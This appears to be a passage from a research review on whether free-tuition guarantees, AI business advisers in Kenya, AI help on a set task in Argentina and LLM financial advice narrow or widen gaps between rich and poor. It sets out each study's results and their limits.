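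The researchers also learned that the admissions office had given some students with the offer another chance to attend the main campus, in Ann Arbor, by transferring after a year at one of the university's two less selective campuses, in Dearborn or Flint. Hardly anyone in the comparison group took this route. Students who started at those two campuses account for about a fifth of the rise in degrees from highly selective colleges, so the promise of free tuition did not produce the whole effect. The 15-point rise in first-year enrolment at Ann Arbor does not include these students.

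### Knowledge, paperwork, uncertainty or money

The Michigan letter told students about free tuition, waived the forms and removed the risk of a bill. *The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which tested which of these mattered with 1,796 low-income high achievers at 477 Michigan schools. By then the university had a free tuition programme for families with incomes of up to $65,000 and assets of up to $50,000. Students still had to use the usual aid forms to prove that they qualified, and they found out whether they did only after the university admitted them.

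One group of students received a letter that described this programme. Another received a nearly identical letter in which one paragraph guaranteed four years of free tuition if the university admitted them. The rest got ordinary recruitment material.

| What the university sent | Applied | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruitment material | 35% | 17% |
| Description of the free tuition programme | 44% | 18% |
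| Guarantee of free tuition | 63% | 26% |

Information led some students to apply but had no detectable effect on enrolment. The guarantee raised enrolment by 7.7 percentage points more than information did, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 14 points. So once these students had an attractive letter that praised their grades and explained the aid, lack of knowledge was at most a small part of what kept them from enrolling.

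Extra money can't easily explain the difference. Students who enrolled with the guarantee got about $1,400 a year more in grants than those who enrolled without it. But that would explain the result only if a 1% rise in grants raised enrolment by about 9%, and a scholarship experiment in Nebraska implies a rise of 0.12%. In the original Michigan experiment, the guarantee worked even better although it brought students no extra grants.

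Burland and colleagues also doubt that students were avoiding the forms, because at least 98% of the students who enrolled completed the FAFSA, including those with the guarantee. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the researchers had form data only for students who enrolled and could not tell how many others the paperwork had deterred. A student who already has a place at a good university, and could get further help with rent and food, has a strong reason to complete a form that might have put them off applying a few months before.

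They think the main obstacle was uncertainty. Among students who enrolled without the guarantee, 88% got enough grants to cover their tuition and 12% did not, and applicants couldn't know in advance which group they would be in. A family with savings can take a one-in-eight chance of having to pay part of a $16,000 bill, but a family without savings might choose a college that looks cheaper. Ordinary aid also requires a new application every year, so the risk returns each time. Some students may simply have preferred a guarantee of free tuition to a high chance of it.

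The experiment can't separate the effect of certainty from that of the guarantee's other features, such as the four-year commitment and the lack of forms. Students who got the description also had to compare the income and asset limits with their family's finances, whereas the university had already checked that students with the guarantee had low incomes.

Paperwork seems to have mattered more at H&R Block. Only 40% of the young dependants there submitted the aid form without help, and many were not outstanding students whom a university was trying to recruit. The two results are compatible because families can fail at different points in the same process. Both the tax preparer and the guarantee spared families work, since the preparer filled in the form and eligibility was checked in advance for the guarantee.

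American students also had aid they could claim. Nobody in Jensen's experiment offered to replace the wages that the poorest Dominican boys would lose by attending school, and a clearer explanation or a completed form would not have reduced that loss. Help with an application can make up for a lack of money only if there is aid to apply for.

### If richer families got the same help

Most of these trials left out richer families, so they can't show whether the gap would narrow if everyone got the same help.

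Dynarski and colleagues compare the Michigan students with better-off students who had similar grades and test scores. In the first autumn after high school, about 20% of the better-off students went to a highly selective college, compared with 14% of the poorer students without the guarantee and 26% of those with it. The guarantee therefore reversed the gap, but the better-off students did not receive it.

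The tuition guarantee cost Michigan little because nearly all its recipients would have paid no tuition anyway. Extending it to students whose parents could pay would be expensive. Help with the FAFSA, like advice about other benefits, is worth most to poorer families even if everyone can have it, because a rich family could spend the same eight minutes with a tax preparer and get no grant.

Rich and poor students can both use general information, such as the fact that schooling raises earnings or a list of suitable colleges. Jensen's experiment widened the gap between them. Of these experiments, it is the closest to a service open to everyone, because boys at the chosen schools heard the same figures whatever their families earned.

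There is little sign that the Michigan guarantee favoured the slightly better off among poor students. It raised enrolment by 14.7 percentage points among students who qualified for free school meals and by 11.5 points among those with somewhat higher family incomes, who qualified only for reduced-price meals. This difference could easily be due to chance. The guarantee raised applications most among students in rural schools, who had been among the least likely to apply.

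But few poor students had the grades to receive the offer. Over the two years of the original experiment, 3,910 Michigan students met both the income and academic requirements, while about 52,000 met only the income requirement. Even if the university had sent the guarantee to all 3,910, it would have reached only about 7% of the low-income students in those school years.

The number of places also limits what such offers can do. Because of the guarantee, about 150 more low-income students a year came to Ann Arbor, where the first-year class was then just over 6,000. If the class does not grow, each of them takes a place that another student would have had. Burland and colleagues warn that better information and clearer promises cannot create more places at good colleges. Michigan's first-year class has grown by about a third since 2015, but many elite colleges have responded to rising demand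 by turning more applicants away.

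## An AI business adviser in Kenya, and AI help on set tasks

A tax preparer can help a family complete a student aid form in eight minutes, but a shop owner who wants higher profits has to choose from dozens of possible changes and then make them work. In a randomised trial in Kenya, a free AI adviser lowered the sales and profits of owners who were already doing badly, and may have raised those of owners who were doing well. In a study in Argentina, people used AI to answer a single email about a business problem, and the less educated gained most.

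### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, report a trial with 640 small business owners across Kenya. They began recruiting in May 2023 with Facebook advertisements for a short paid survey. The advertisements did not mention AI, because that might have attracted enthusiasts or prompted owners in the comparison group to try AI. To join, owners had to complete three surveys over about three months, which screened out people likely to drop out. Of those who joined, 97% answered all four later surveys.

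The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Food, clothing and farming were the most common trades. Average monthly profit before the trial was 19,550 Kenyan shillings, or about $120.

The researchers gave 322 owners free use of an assistant on WhatsApp, a messaging app that nearly 90% of Kenyans use. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with instructions that the researchers had refined over several months with the help of Kenyan business owners. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The owner could type a number to learn more about that suggestion. The researchers instructed it to use simple English and avoid costly or high-tech ideas. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest family, friends or a chama (an informal savings group) rather than venture capital.

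A five-minute online lesson warned owners that the assistant could be wrong and advised them to describe their situation in detail, because it had no information about their business beyond what they typed.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Both groups got regular reminders to use what they were given. People rarely read such guides, and only one participant mentioned them when later describing changes to their business, so the guides worked as a placebo. Because both groups had received something from the researchers, they had a similar reason to exaggerate their results.

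Four surveys over the next two months asked owners for their revenue and profit in the past 7 days and the past 30 days. Revenue was all the money that came in from customers, and profit was what remained after expenses, before the owner took any pay. The researchers combined the four answers into one index:

performance = the average, over the four measures, of (owner's result − comparison group's mean) ÷ comparison group's standard deviation

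They capped extreme values so that a few large businesses would not dominate, and adjusted for how each owner had done before the trial.

### Who gained and who lost

Before the trial, the researchers planned to compare owners above and below the median on the same index. The table gives the results from the 2024 working paper.

| Group | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
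|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers (below the median) | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers (above the median) | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the two groups | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the difference in effect between low and high performers at over 0.20 standard deviations. The assistant made low performers do nearly 10% worse, and it may have made high performers do over 15% better. A small effect in standard deviations is a large percentage for low performers because they started with little revenue and profit.

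"Worse" here means worse than similar owners who got the guides. Businesses in both groups were growing, and average monthly profit in the comparison group rose from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings during the study.

For high performers, a 15% gain would match the best training programmes with human teachers or mentors, which typically cost hundreds of dollars per person, while the assistant cost a few dollars. But if high performers gained 15% and low performers lost 10%, the assistant also widened the relative gap between them by about 28% (1.15 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.28), and the absolute gap widened too.

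### What owners asked and what the assistant answered

Otis and colleagues found little difference in what high and low performers asked the assistant, which might otherwise have helped explain their different results. Both groups asked mostly about new business ideas, farming, finances and customers. They also used the assistant about equally. 90% of low performers asked a question, compared with 86% of high performers, and the median low performer sent nine messages, compared with eight for the median high performer. Richer and poorer people more generally may still ask AI different things about money.

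The researchers also trained a program to predict whether an owner was a high or low performer from the text of the owner's questions. According to the working paper, it was right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It did no better with the assistant's answers. The median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice, and the answers to the two groups were about equally long.

These tests could have missed subtle differences in quality. But neither group gave the assistant much detail, despite the lesson on describing their situation. The average question was about 14 words long, so a lot of the advice was bound to be generic.

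### Which advice they followed

The surveys asked owners to describe any new products, services or methods. In their descriptions, both high and low performers tended to use words from the assistant's advice, even after accounting for the words in their questions. So both groups seem to have acted on some of the advice, high performers slightly more.

High and low performers appear to have acted on different parts of the advice. Among low performers, 41% of those with the guides mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points. It had no such effect on high performers. They were more likely to credit the assistant unprompted when they described their changes, and they used more unusual words, which suggests more specific ideas. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle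 East, gives examples. The owner of a cybercafe started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash brought in a popular new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

Discounts can easily lose money for a business with thin margins. Suppose a shop buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60. A 10% discount cuts the price to 54 and the margin from 10 shillings to 4, so the shop has to sell two and a half times as much milk to make the same profit.

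The study's appendix includes two full conversations. In one, a low-performing milk seller had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, adding small gifts, reassuring people about quality, talking to customers more, and offering flexible prices. The seller chose flexible prices and got a list that included bulk discounts and "buy one get one free", though the problem had started with higher costs. Later the seller asked what else to stock, tried yoghurt and cheese, could not find a reliable supplier, and reported that customers disliked the new products. The assistant then suggested more ideas, including cheese-making and paid workshops on dairy products.

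The other conversation was with a high performer who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. The assistant suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that higher prices might scare away customers on low incomes. When the assistant recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not reflect everyday trade. The owner tried one special meal, which earned a fair return, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant advised adding one dish at a time.

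The fast-food owner questioned the advice and made it more useful, while the milk seller mostly asked for more of it. But two conversations can only illustrate this explanation, and the appendix does not include either owner's profits.

It is also hard to blame discounts and advertising for the losses, because successful owners used them too. Among high performers who got only the guides, 55% mentioned them, compared with 53% of low performers with the assistant. Discounts and advertising may have suited the struggling businesses less well, or their owners may have used them badly, but the trial did not test whether these changes caused the losses.

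Otis and colleagues also proposed this explanation after seeing the results. In a February 2024 draft, they instead concluded that low performers did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. They had planned to look for causes in seven areas, including management practices, time management and innovation, but found no consistent pattern in any of them. The evidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why.

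### How far to trust the result

The loss among low performers is better established than the gain among high performers. Only the loss remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several effects. They had also planned to compare men with women and frequent ChatGPT users with others, but found no clear difference in either case. The difference between low and high performers remained statistically significant after they corrected for making all three comparisons.

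The choice of measure matters more. The researchers had planned four versions of their index, two in shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, which comes closer to measuring percentage changes. The log-like versions gave the weakest results. Otis and colleagues set them aside for good reasons, including the enormous weight these versions put on owners who reported zero profit or revenue. They also argue that changes in shillings are a clearer measure of gaps. But the weaker log-like results mean the trial is stronger evidence of a wider absolute gap than of a wider relative gap.

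The trial also covered only two months after owners got the assistant. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring in customers later, so some of the low performers' losses could have been temporary.

Low performers in this trial were not necessarily poor, and some may have had a second income or a well-off family. Everyone had a business, a phone and a Facebook account, and 53% had finished college. But a business owner's profit is income, so the trial measured something closer to the gap between rich and poor than experiments that sort people by test scores do. Its planned comparisons did not divide owners by education or household wealth, so it cannot show whether the assistant harmed the poorest owners in particular.

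### Better models and better assistants

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model might ask the milk seller about costs before suggesting a discount, or work out how many more litres the shop would have to sell to make up for it. If the Kenyan assistant did harm mainly by mixing good ideas with generic ones, an adviser that filtered out the generic ones could help struggling owners most. But a better model would still depend on what owners tell it, and they would have to carry out the advice.

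MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists changes that might protect weaker users. The assistant could be given access to the owner's accounts, and it could ask for background before answering, warn about tactics that destroy profit margins, or refer important decisions to a person. The Kenyan trial did not test any of these changes.

More recent experiments on business and AI measure other outcomes. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested Vantage, a tool students used to practise business skills. The 36 students who had it scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for the 16 without it. The difference is barely statistically significant, and a good plan does not guarantee a profitable business.

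*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) is closer to the Kenyan trial because it measured sales. In its online retail experiments, smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more from AI than large, established ones, but most of these differences could be due to chance. The experiments showed no sign that AI hurt the weaker businesses.

### One email in Argentina

In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, everyone had the same problem to solve. Participants played an employee of a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance store. Their boss emailed them a short report with text, a chart and a table, and asked what had gone wrong and what to do about it. The participants were aged 25 to 45 and did the task online in late 2025. They could earn up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers, depending on how well they did.

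The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a college or vocational degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half. Participants with AI could use a chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already contained the report. Everyone else was supposed to work alone, but the researchers suspect that 13% of them secretly used AI, which probably makes the measured benefit of AI too small.

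A second AI model marked the replies out of ten, with two-thirds of the marks for content and one-third for writing. Its marks closely matched those of two economics students who graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI.

The quarter of the gap that remained with the assistant was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap closed completely. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. Studies from 2023 of professional writers, management consultants and customer-support agents had similarly found that the weaker or less experienced workers gained most.

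The participants got this benefit with little effort. They sent the assistant about three messages on average, and 64% of those who used it pasted a complete piece of its text into their reply. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often combined its text with their own.

### After the researchers removed the assistant

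Right after the task, all participants answered questions about it without AI. They had to tell their boss, who had supposedly not read the email yet, the main cause of the problem, and answer two multiple-choice questions that tested what they had understood and remembered.

| Gap between more and less educated participants (standard deviations) | Never had AI | Had AI for the email |
|---|---|---|
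| Email, with AI for the second group only | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up questions, without AI for anyone | 0.300 | 0.200 |

Most of the equalising effect therefore disappeared once people no longer had the assistant. Less educated people who had used it kept some benefit, doing 0.171 standard deviations better on the follow-up than less educated people who had not. But the gap between more and less educated people was not significantly smaller among those who had used the assistant than among those who had never had AI.

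How much people retained seems to depend on how they had worked. Among those who got a lot of help from the assistant, some spent little time on the task and others spent longer. Both groups did equally well on the email, but those who had spent longer scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the follow-up. The researchers did not assign people to either way of working, so those who spent longer may just have been more conscientious.

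The follow-up came only minutes after the email and covered the same problem, so it cannot show whether participants would handle a new problem better a month later. This may not matter much to someone who needs the answer and can always use the assistant again.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

The reply to the boss was a set task. Somebody else had defined the problem and supplied the facts, and the finished text was the result, so a participant who pasted in a good answer got credit for it.

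The Kenyan assistant gave open-ended advice, which earned an owner nothing until they chose a suggestion, paid to carry it out and made it work with real customers. Otis and colleagues think this is why their result differs from those of earlier experiments. People gain whether or not they have good judgement when nearly everything the AI produces is useful, but if it mixes good and bad suggestions, the result depends on which ones they pick.

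Suppose two owners receive the same 15 suggestions. Five would each raise profits by $20 a month, and the other ten would each lower them by $10. An owner who follows three at random breaks even on average. If the first owner chooses good suggestions 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time, following three gains the first an average of $24 a month and loses the second $12. The gap between their monthly profits grows by $36.

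In terms of the four steps from an offer to a gain, the Kenyan groups were about equally likely to use the assistant (u) and seem to have received equally sound advice (q), but they differed in how they acted on it (a). Low performers followed parts of the advice that seem to have made them worse off, whereas ignoring it would have done them no harm.

The experiments may also have produced different results partly because they measured performance differently. The Argentine participants also had to propose a solution to a business problem, but nobody carried out their proposals, and only one of the ten marks for content was for being realistic. A proposal to cut prices could have scored well even if it would have lost money in an actual cafeteria. If the Kenyan researchers had graded business plans instead of recording profits, they might also have found that the assistant helped low performers.

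*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also separates simple tasks from complex ones and places the Kenyan trial among the complex ones, but it has only two field experiments in that category. Cruces and colleagues mention a debating competition in which stronger university debaters gained more from AI. That result fits the distinction, since a speaker still has to choose arguments and deliver them. The evidence on software development fits it less well. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, the less experienced gained more, but in data on more than 160,000 developers, the gains went mostly to experienced ones.

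The trials in Kenya and Argentina also differed in length, AI model and how they sorted people. A direct test would give the same people the same assistant for both set tasks and open-ended advice. Until someone runs one, the distinction between the two is a plausible explanation that fits most of the evidence.

### Skill with AI as a new dividing line

Learning a subject falls in between, because the student decides what to ask but an exam sets the standard for a good result. In the experiment behind *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how LLMs work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, classmates and anything else except LLMs.

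The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam, and the group without AI scored 48%. This comparison is less reliable because more students dropped out of the group without AI (20) than out of the ChatGPT group (9).

Skill at using AI, rather than grades or prior knowledge, predicted who gained most from it. Anand and Idan, who ran the experiment, define this skill as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Beginners who had this skill gained more than anyone else, but other beginners gained little.

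The paper is unclear about how the researchers measured the skill. It is listed in one place among the things students rated themselves on, but according to another passage, students never rated themselves on it and the researchers inferred it from behaviour. If students did rate themselves, the result could partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm.

Anand and Idan also gave some beginners a list of essential topics in a recommended order. These beginners scored 45%, compared with 38% for those who had ChatGPT alone. Their scores were also less spread out, and the list seemed to help the least skilled users most. These results are only weakly significant, but they make sense if beginners struggle mainly with knowing what to ask next. Another group had to study for an extra hour a day and did no better.

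In Argentina, skill with AI rose somewhat with education. More educated participants were about 7 percentage points more likely to start with a very specific prompt, and they were more likely to have used AI before (77% against 68%). Prior use is a measure of experience rather than skill, though, and in Kenya, owners who used ChatGPT at least once a week did not clearly gain more from the assistant than those who used it less. The Kenyan sources also give conflicting figures for owners' experience. In the appendix, 36% were weekly users, but in the researchers' article for managers, 80% had never used such a tool.

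### Equal performance and unequal pay

Even if AI helps less educated people do set tasks nearly as well as everyone else, income inequality could still grow because people do different work, as Lichtinger argues. AI can draft a legal memo but cannot clean a hotel room. If it makes well-paid office work much more productive and barely changes low-paid service work, the gap between office and service workers could widen even while the gap among people writing the same memo narrows.

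His second point is that in these experiments every worker gets a tool and keeps the task. An employer might instead give the task to the AI and hire fewer people, and those who aren't hired would gain nothing from the tool. In Lichtinger's research with Hosseini, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment sharply compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.

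But Lichtinger also says that if AI reduces the expertise a well-paid job requires, more people can compete for it, which would hold down pay at the top. He considers the overall effect an open question.

This objection applies more to Argentina than to Kenya. The Argentine experiment measured marks, which become income only if an employer pays for better work. The Kenyan owners worked for themselves, so they kept any extra profit. However, the trial gave the assistant to only 322 people in a country of more than 50 million, and probably few of their competitors had anything like it. Otis and colleagues point out that if most shops used AI, they might all improve in the same ways and compete on price, which would lower profits for everyone. Customers, many of them poor, would then get some of the benefit through cheaper goods.

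## Financial advice from language models

The Kenyan trial recorded what business owners earned but could not measure well how sound the assistant's advice was. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured what an LLM recommends when ordinary Americans ask about saving and investing, then calculated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. Nearly all would have more than $10,000 by age 30. But the advice varied with who wrote the question, and the advice given to people who knew less about finance would lead to about 4% less wealth at age 60.

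### From a typed question to a lifetime of savings

The researchers recruited 1,000 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 952 after quality checks. Each person wrote three prompts (messages to an AI). One described their situation, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to invest. The three prompts averaged 97 words in total, and about a quarter of people gave no figures.

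The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 imaginary people, who start work at 22 with no savings and retire at 65. Each year of each life has five steps:

1. The simulation picks the prompts of a random survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's income, savings and age with those of the imaginary person.
2. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when the researchers ran their main analysis, replies in up to 200 words.
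3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into dollar amounts for spending, cash and bonds, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
4. The simulation draws the year's luck from US data, including pay rises, job losses and investment returns.
5. The person enters the next year with their new savings, and the simulation picks new prompts.

In one example, the imaginary person was 26, took home $62,223 a year and had $24,380 saved. The prompts came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund covering three to six months of essentials, low-cost index funds, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $12,445 for share funds.

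### What the advice would add

A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's savings. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that around 40% of the whole sample had less than that amount.

In the simulation, almost everyone came to own shares, mainly through diversified funds. Shares made up about 65% of their savings on average, and that proportion fell with age after 45. Workers saved an average of 17% of their take-home pay. Those still working in their early sixties had an average of $2.1 million, well above the $1.3 million in the researchers' model of optimal lifetime saving. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

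These large gains require people to follow the advice perfectly for decades. Applying a single year's advice to the respondents' real finances raised share ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and many people still had less than $10,000.

The simulated people also have simpler finances than most poor households. They cannot borrow and have no debts. "Debt" was one of the most common words in the prompts, but GPT-5 Mini counted debt payments as ordinary spending. The simulation therefore does not capture the benefit of any good advice GPT-5.2 gave about which loan to repay first.

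When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended saving a share of income about 10 percentage points lower than it did for similar people whose prompts did not mention hardship.

### Bad advice after losing a job

GPT-5.2's worst advice was for people who had lost their jobs. Their incomes fell by about half, and it recommended cutting spending by about as much, even when they had enough savings to avoid this. Unemployed people in their twenties received an average of $16,449 a year. Under its advice, they spent $13,363 and saved the rest, although they already had about $29,000 saved on average. In the researchers' model of optimal behaviour, unemployed people of the same age drew on their savings and spent $19,687.

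Following the advice would also mean giving up a lot of spending now to save more. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. It is usually slightly below 1. The value that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034, which means caring more about next year than about this one. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model might recommend saving so much because people tend to save less than they are told to. But a poor family that followed the advice would give up things it needs.

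Much of the advice followed rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule that left many retirees spending less than they could afford.

GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which robo-advisors do automatically. It advised people on where to put new savings but mostly didn't suggest changing their existing investments.

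### What a structured prompt improved

The researchers also tested a prompt they wrote themselves. It listed the person's age, income, past earnings and savings, and gave assumptions about taxes, pensions and investment returns. In it, they told GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser with academic training in lifetime financial planning.

With the structured prompt, GPT-5.2 relied less on round numbers and recommended that retirees spend more of their savings. It also recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss, and spending recovered faster. The discount factor that best fitted the advice fell to 0.99. But the prompt did not lead to more rebalancing.

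Supplying missing facts does not seem to explain most of the improvement. In another test, the researchers added the person's finances to the survey respondents' own prompts and asked GPT-5.2 directly for dollar amounts. The share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 19%, but the advice after a job loss hardly changed. The instruction to plan over a lifetime, or something else in the framing, probably mattered more.

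People who don't know how to write such a prompt could still benefit, because the company that runs a chatbot could add similar instructions that users don't see. The structured prompt might also reduce the differences between groups of users. It contains nothing in the user's own words, so two people with the same finances would send the same prompt, whatever they know about investing. But it leaves out anything else they want to say, and it assumes that everyone is single with no dependants. A practical version would need to ask about children and sick parents.

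### Whose questions led to less wealth

To compare groups, the researchers repeated the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time. The imaginary people had the same incomes, job losses and investment returns each time.

| Who wrote the prompts | Compared with | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five finance questions wrong | People who got all five right | −$46,000 (4.1%) | 1.6 points less of their savings in shares |
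| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | −$100,000 (5.7%) | Lower saving |
| Women | Men | −$60,000 (4.1%) | 2.9 points less of their savings in shares |

These are differences in advice, not in real people's outcomes. The simulation assumes that everybody follows the advice exactly and gives both groups the same income, so it cannot show whether AI advice would widen the gap between rich and poor. The researchers also did not run a comparison by income. The prompts differed only a little by income. People who earned under $50,000 wrote about as much as people who earned over $100,000 (97 words against 93), but slightly fewer of them included any figures (74% against 80%).

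The group with low financial literacy makes up 63% of the sample, so it includes many people who know a fair amount about money. The difference might have been bigger if the group had included only people who got most of the questions wrong. Advice that leads to less wealth at 60 is also not always worse. Shares have historically earned more than bonds, but they are riskier, so someone who dislikes risk may reasonably hold fewer.

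The difference between experienced and inexperienced AI users comes from saving, and a difference in saving is harder to explain by taste for risk. In the paper's examples, the experienced user has $5,000 to invest and tells the AI to assume it is a financial analyst with more than 20 years of experience. The inexperienced user is starting a job at $20 an hour and wants to save $200 a month and begin investing with $50. The simulation replaces users' income and savings but not their goals, so someone with a modest goal could be advised to save little even when the simulated person can afford to save more.

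### What users ask and how the model treats them

People may get different advice because they ask different questions (the demand side) or because the adviser answers the same question differently for different people (the supply side). These causes are hard to separate with human advisers, who can see and hear their clients. Researchers can separate them more easily with an LLM by changing one sentence of a prompt and sending it again.

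Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. For otherwise similar imaginary people, they then estimated how far the writer's gender and the label each changed the proportion of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended for diversified share funds in that year:

change in percentage points = −0.96 (if a woman wrote the prompt) − 0.54 (if the label was "I am a woman")

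Prompts written by women and labelled as women's therefore led to 1.50 points less in share funds than prompts written by men and labelled as men's. About two-thirds of the difference (0.96 ÷ 1.50) came from the demand side and one-third from the supply side. Women wrote more about debt and safe accounts, while men wrote more about shares and strategy.

A gap of 1.5 points is small compared with the random variation in the answers. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation). But a consistent tilt towards safer assets adds up over a working life, while random differences tend to cancel out over many questions.

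Stating the user's race made no detectable difference. Adding "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommended proportion in share funds by 0.03 points, and "I am Asian" changed it by −0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Choukhmane and colleagues warn that AI companies may have trained their models to ignore such statements. A name or dialect might still affect the answer.

The two kinds of difference need different remedies. Only the developer can stop a model from answering a woman differently from a man who asks the same question. Demand-side differences would remain even if the model treated everyone identically, unless it asked people about their circumstances and goals before answering.

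What people ask for can affect the advice they get much more than who they are. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several LLMs to recommend stocks and got undiversified portfolios, largely of companies in the news. One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 assets and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026). By contrast, respondents in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues had asked how to divide their savings between shares and safer options, and individual shares and other undiversified assets made up only about 1% of savings.

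### How much a 5% difference matters

Suppose somebody takes home $30,000 a year and would otherwise reach 60 with almost nothing. A chatbot persuades them to save 10% of their pay from the age of 25, and the savings earn 4% a year after inflation. At 60 they have:

$3,000 × (1.04³⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $221,000

If they write a weaker prompt and end up with 5% less, they lose about $11,000 but still have $210,000. Even if they followed only a tenth of the advice and saved $300 a year, they would have about $22,000, twice the loss from the weaker prompt. For people who now save little, acting on the advice (a) therefore matters far more than small differences in how sound it is (q).

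Somebody who already saves 10% and owns index funds would gain little from the same advice, as the equaliser view predicts. But the advice would narrow the gap only if people with low incomes can spare the money to follow it. The survey also underrepresented the poorest people, since 27% of those who reported their income earned $25,000 or less, compared with 35% of the US population.

The respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI, since 48% had used it for financial advice or information in the past three months. Financial Health Network's *The Data Gap in AI Financial Guidance Tools* (2026) reports that only 7% of consumers used a chatbot for financial advice, up from 3% a year earlier, but notes that other studies find much higher rates.

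### What models assume about people in India and the United States

When a user leaves out their income or savings, the model may have to guess. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to the same request for financial advice from imaginary Indians. These people differed in gender, caste, education, employment, age or district. GPT-4o also had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following its advice.

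| Average estimate of total resources (rupees) | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165,400 | 264,700 | 99,300 |
| After the advice | 263,600 | 386,900 | 123,300 |
| Gain from the advice | 98,200 | 122,200 | 24,000 |

Men ended up with 47% more than women on average, but about four-fifths of that gap existed before any advice, because GPT-4o's estimates of starting wealth were higher for men. A few very large estimates also inflated the averages. After the advice, the median man had 120,000 rupees and the median woman had 100,000.

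The pattern for caste was similar. People in India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are officially classed as disadvantaged, ended up with about 113,000 rupees less than people in the General category, who are outside all the official disadvantaged groups. Only about 26,000 rupees of that gap came from smaller gains. In a second model, which compared the wording of answers to men and women, GPT-4o more often steered women towards cautious saving, community support and work at home, and men towards investing and starting businesses.

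When Mahajan added each person's district to the profiles, the gender gap after the advice shrank from 47% to 8%. The paper concludes that GPT-4o relies less on gender when it knows where somebody lives. That may be partly true, but all the profiles with a district were the same age, apparently 25, while the others ranged from 18 to 70. The gender gap was largest among older people, so leaving them out would have shrunk it anyway.

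GPT-4o also estimated that people in poorer states had less money, and its estimates closely followed real income differences between states. Such an estimate is right on average but could be badly wrong for a particular person, who might then get unsuitable advice. Users can prevent this by giving their real figures, if they know to do so.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether stated income affects models' answers, although they studied teaching rather than financial advice. They asked four models to explain maths and science problems to imaginary students in India and the United States. Every model changed the complexity of its explanations with the student's income, by 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. When all the students' characteristics were combined, the most privileged students got explanations up to 2.55 school grades more complex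 than the least privileged.

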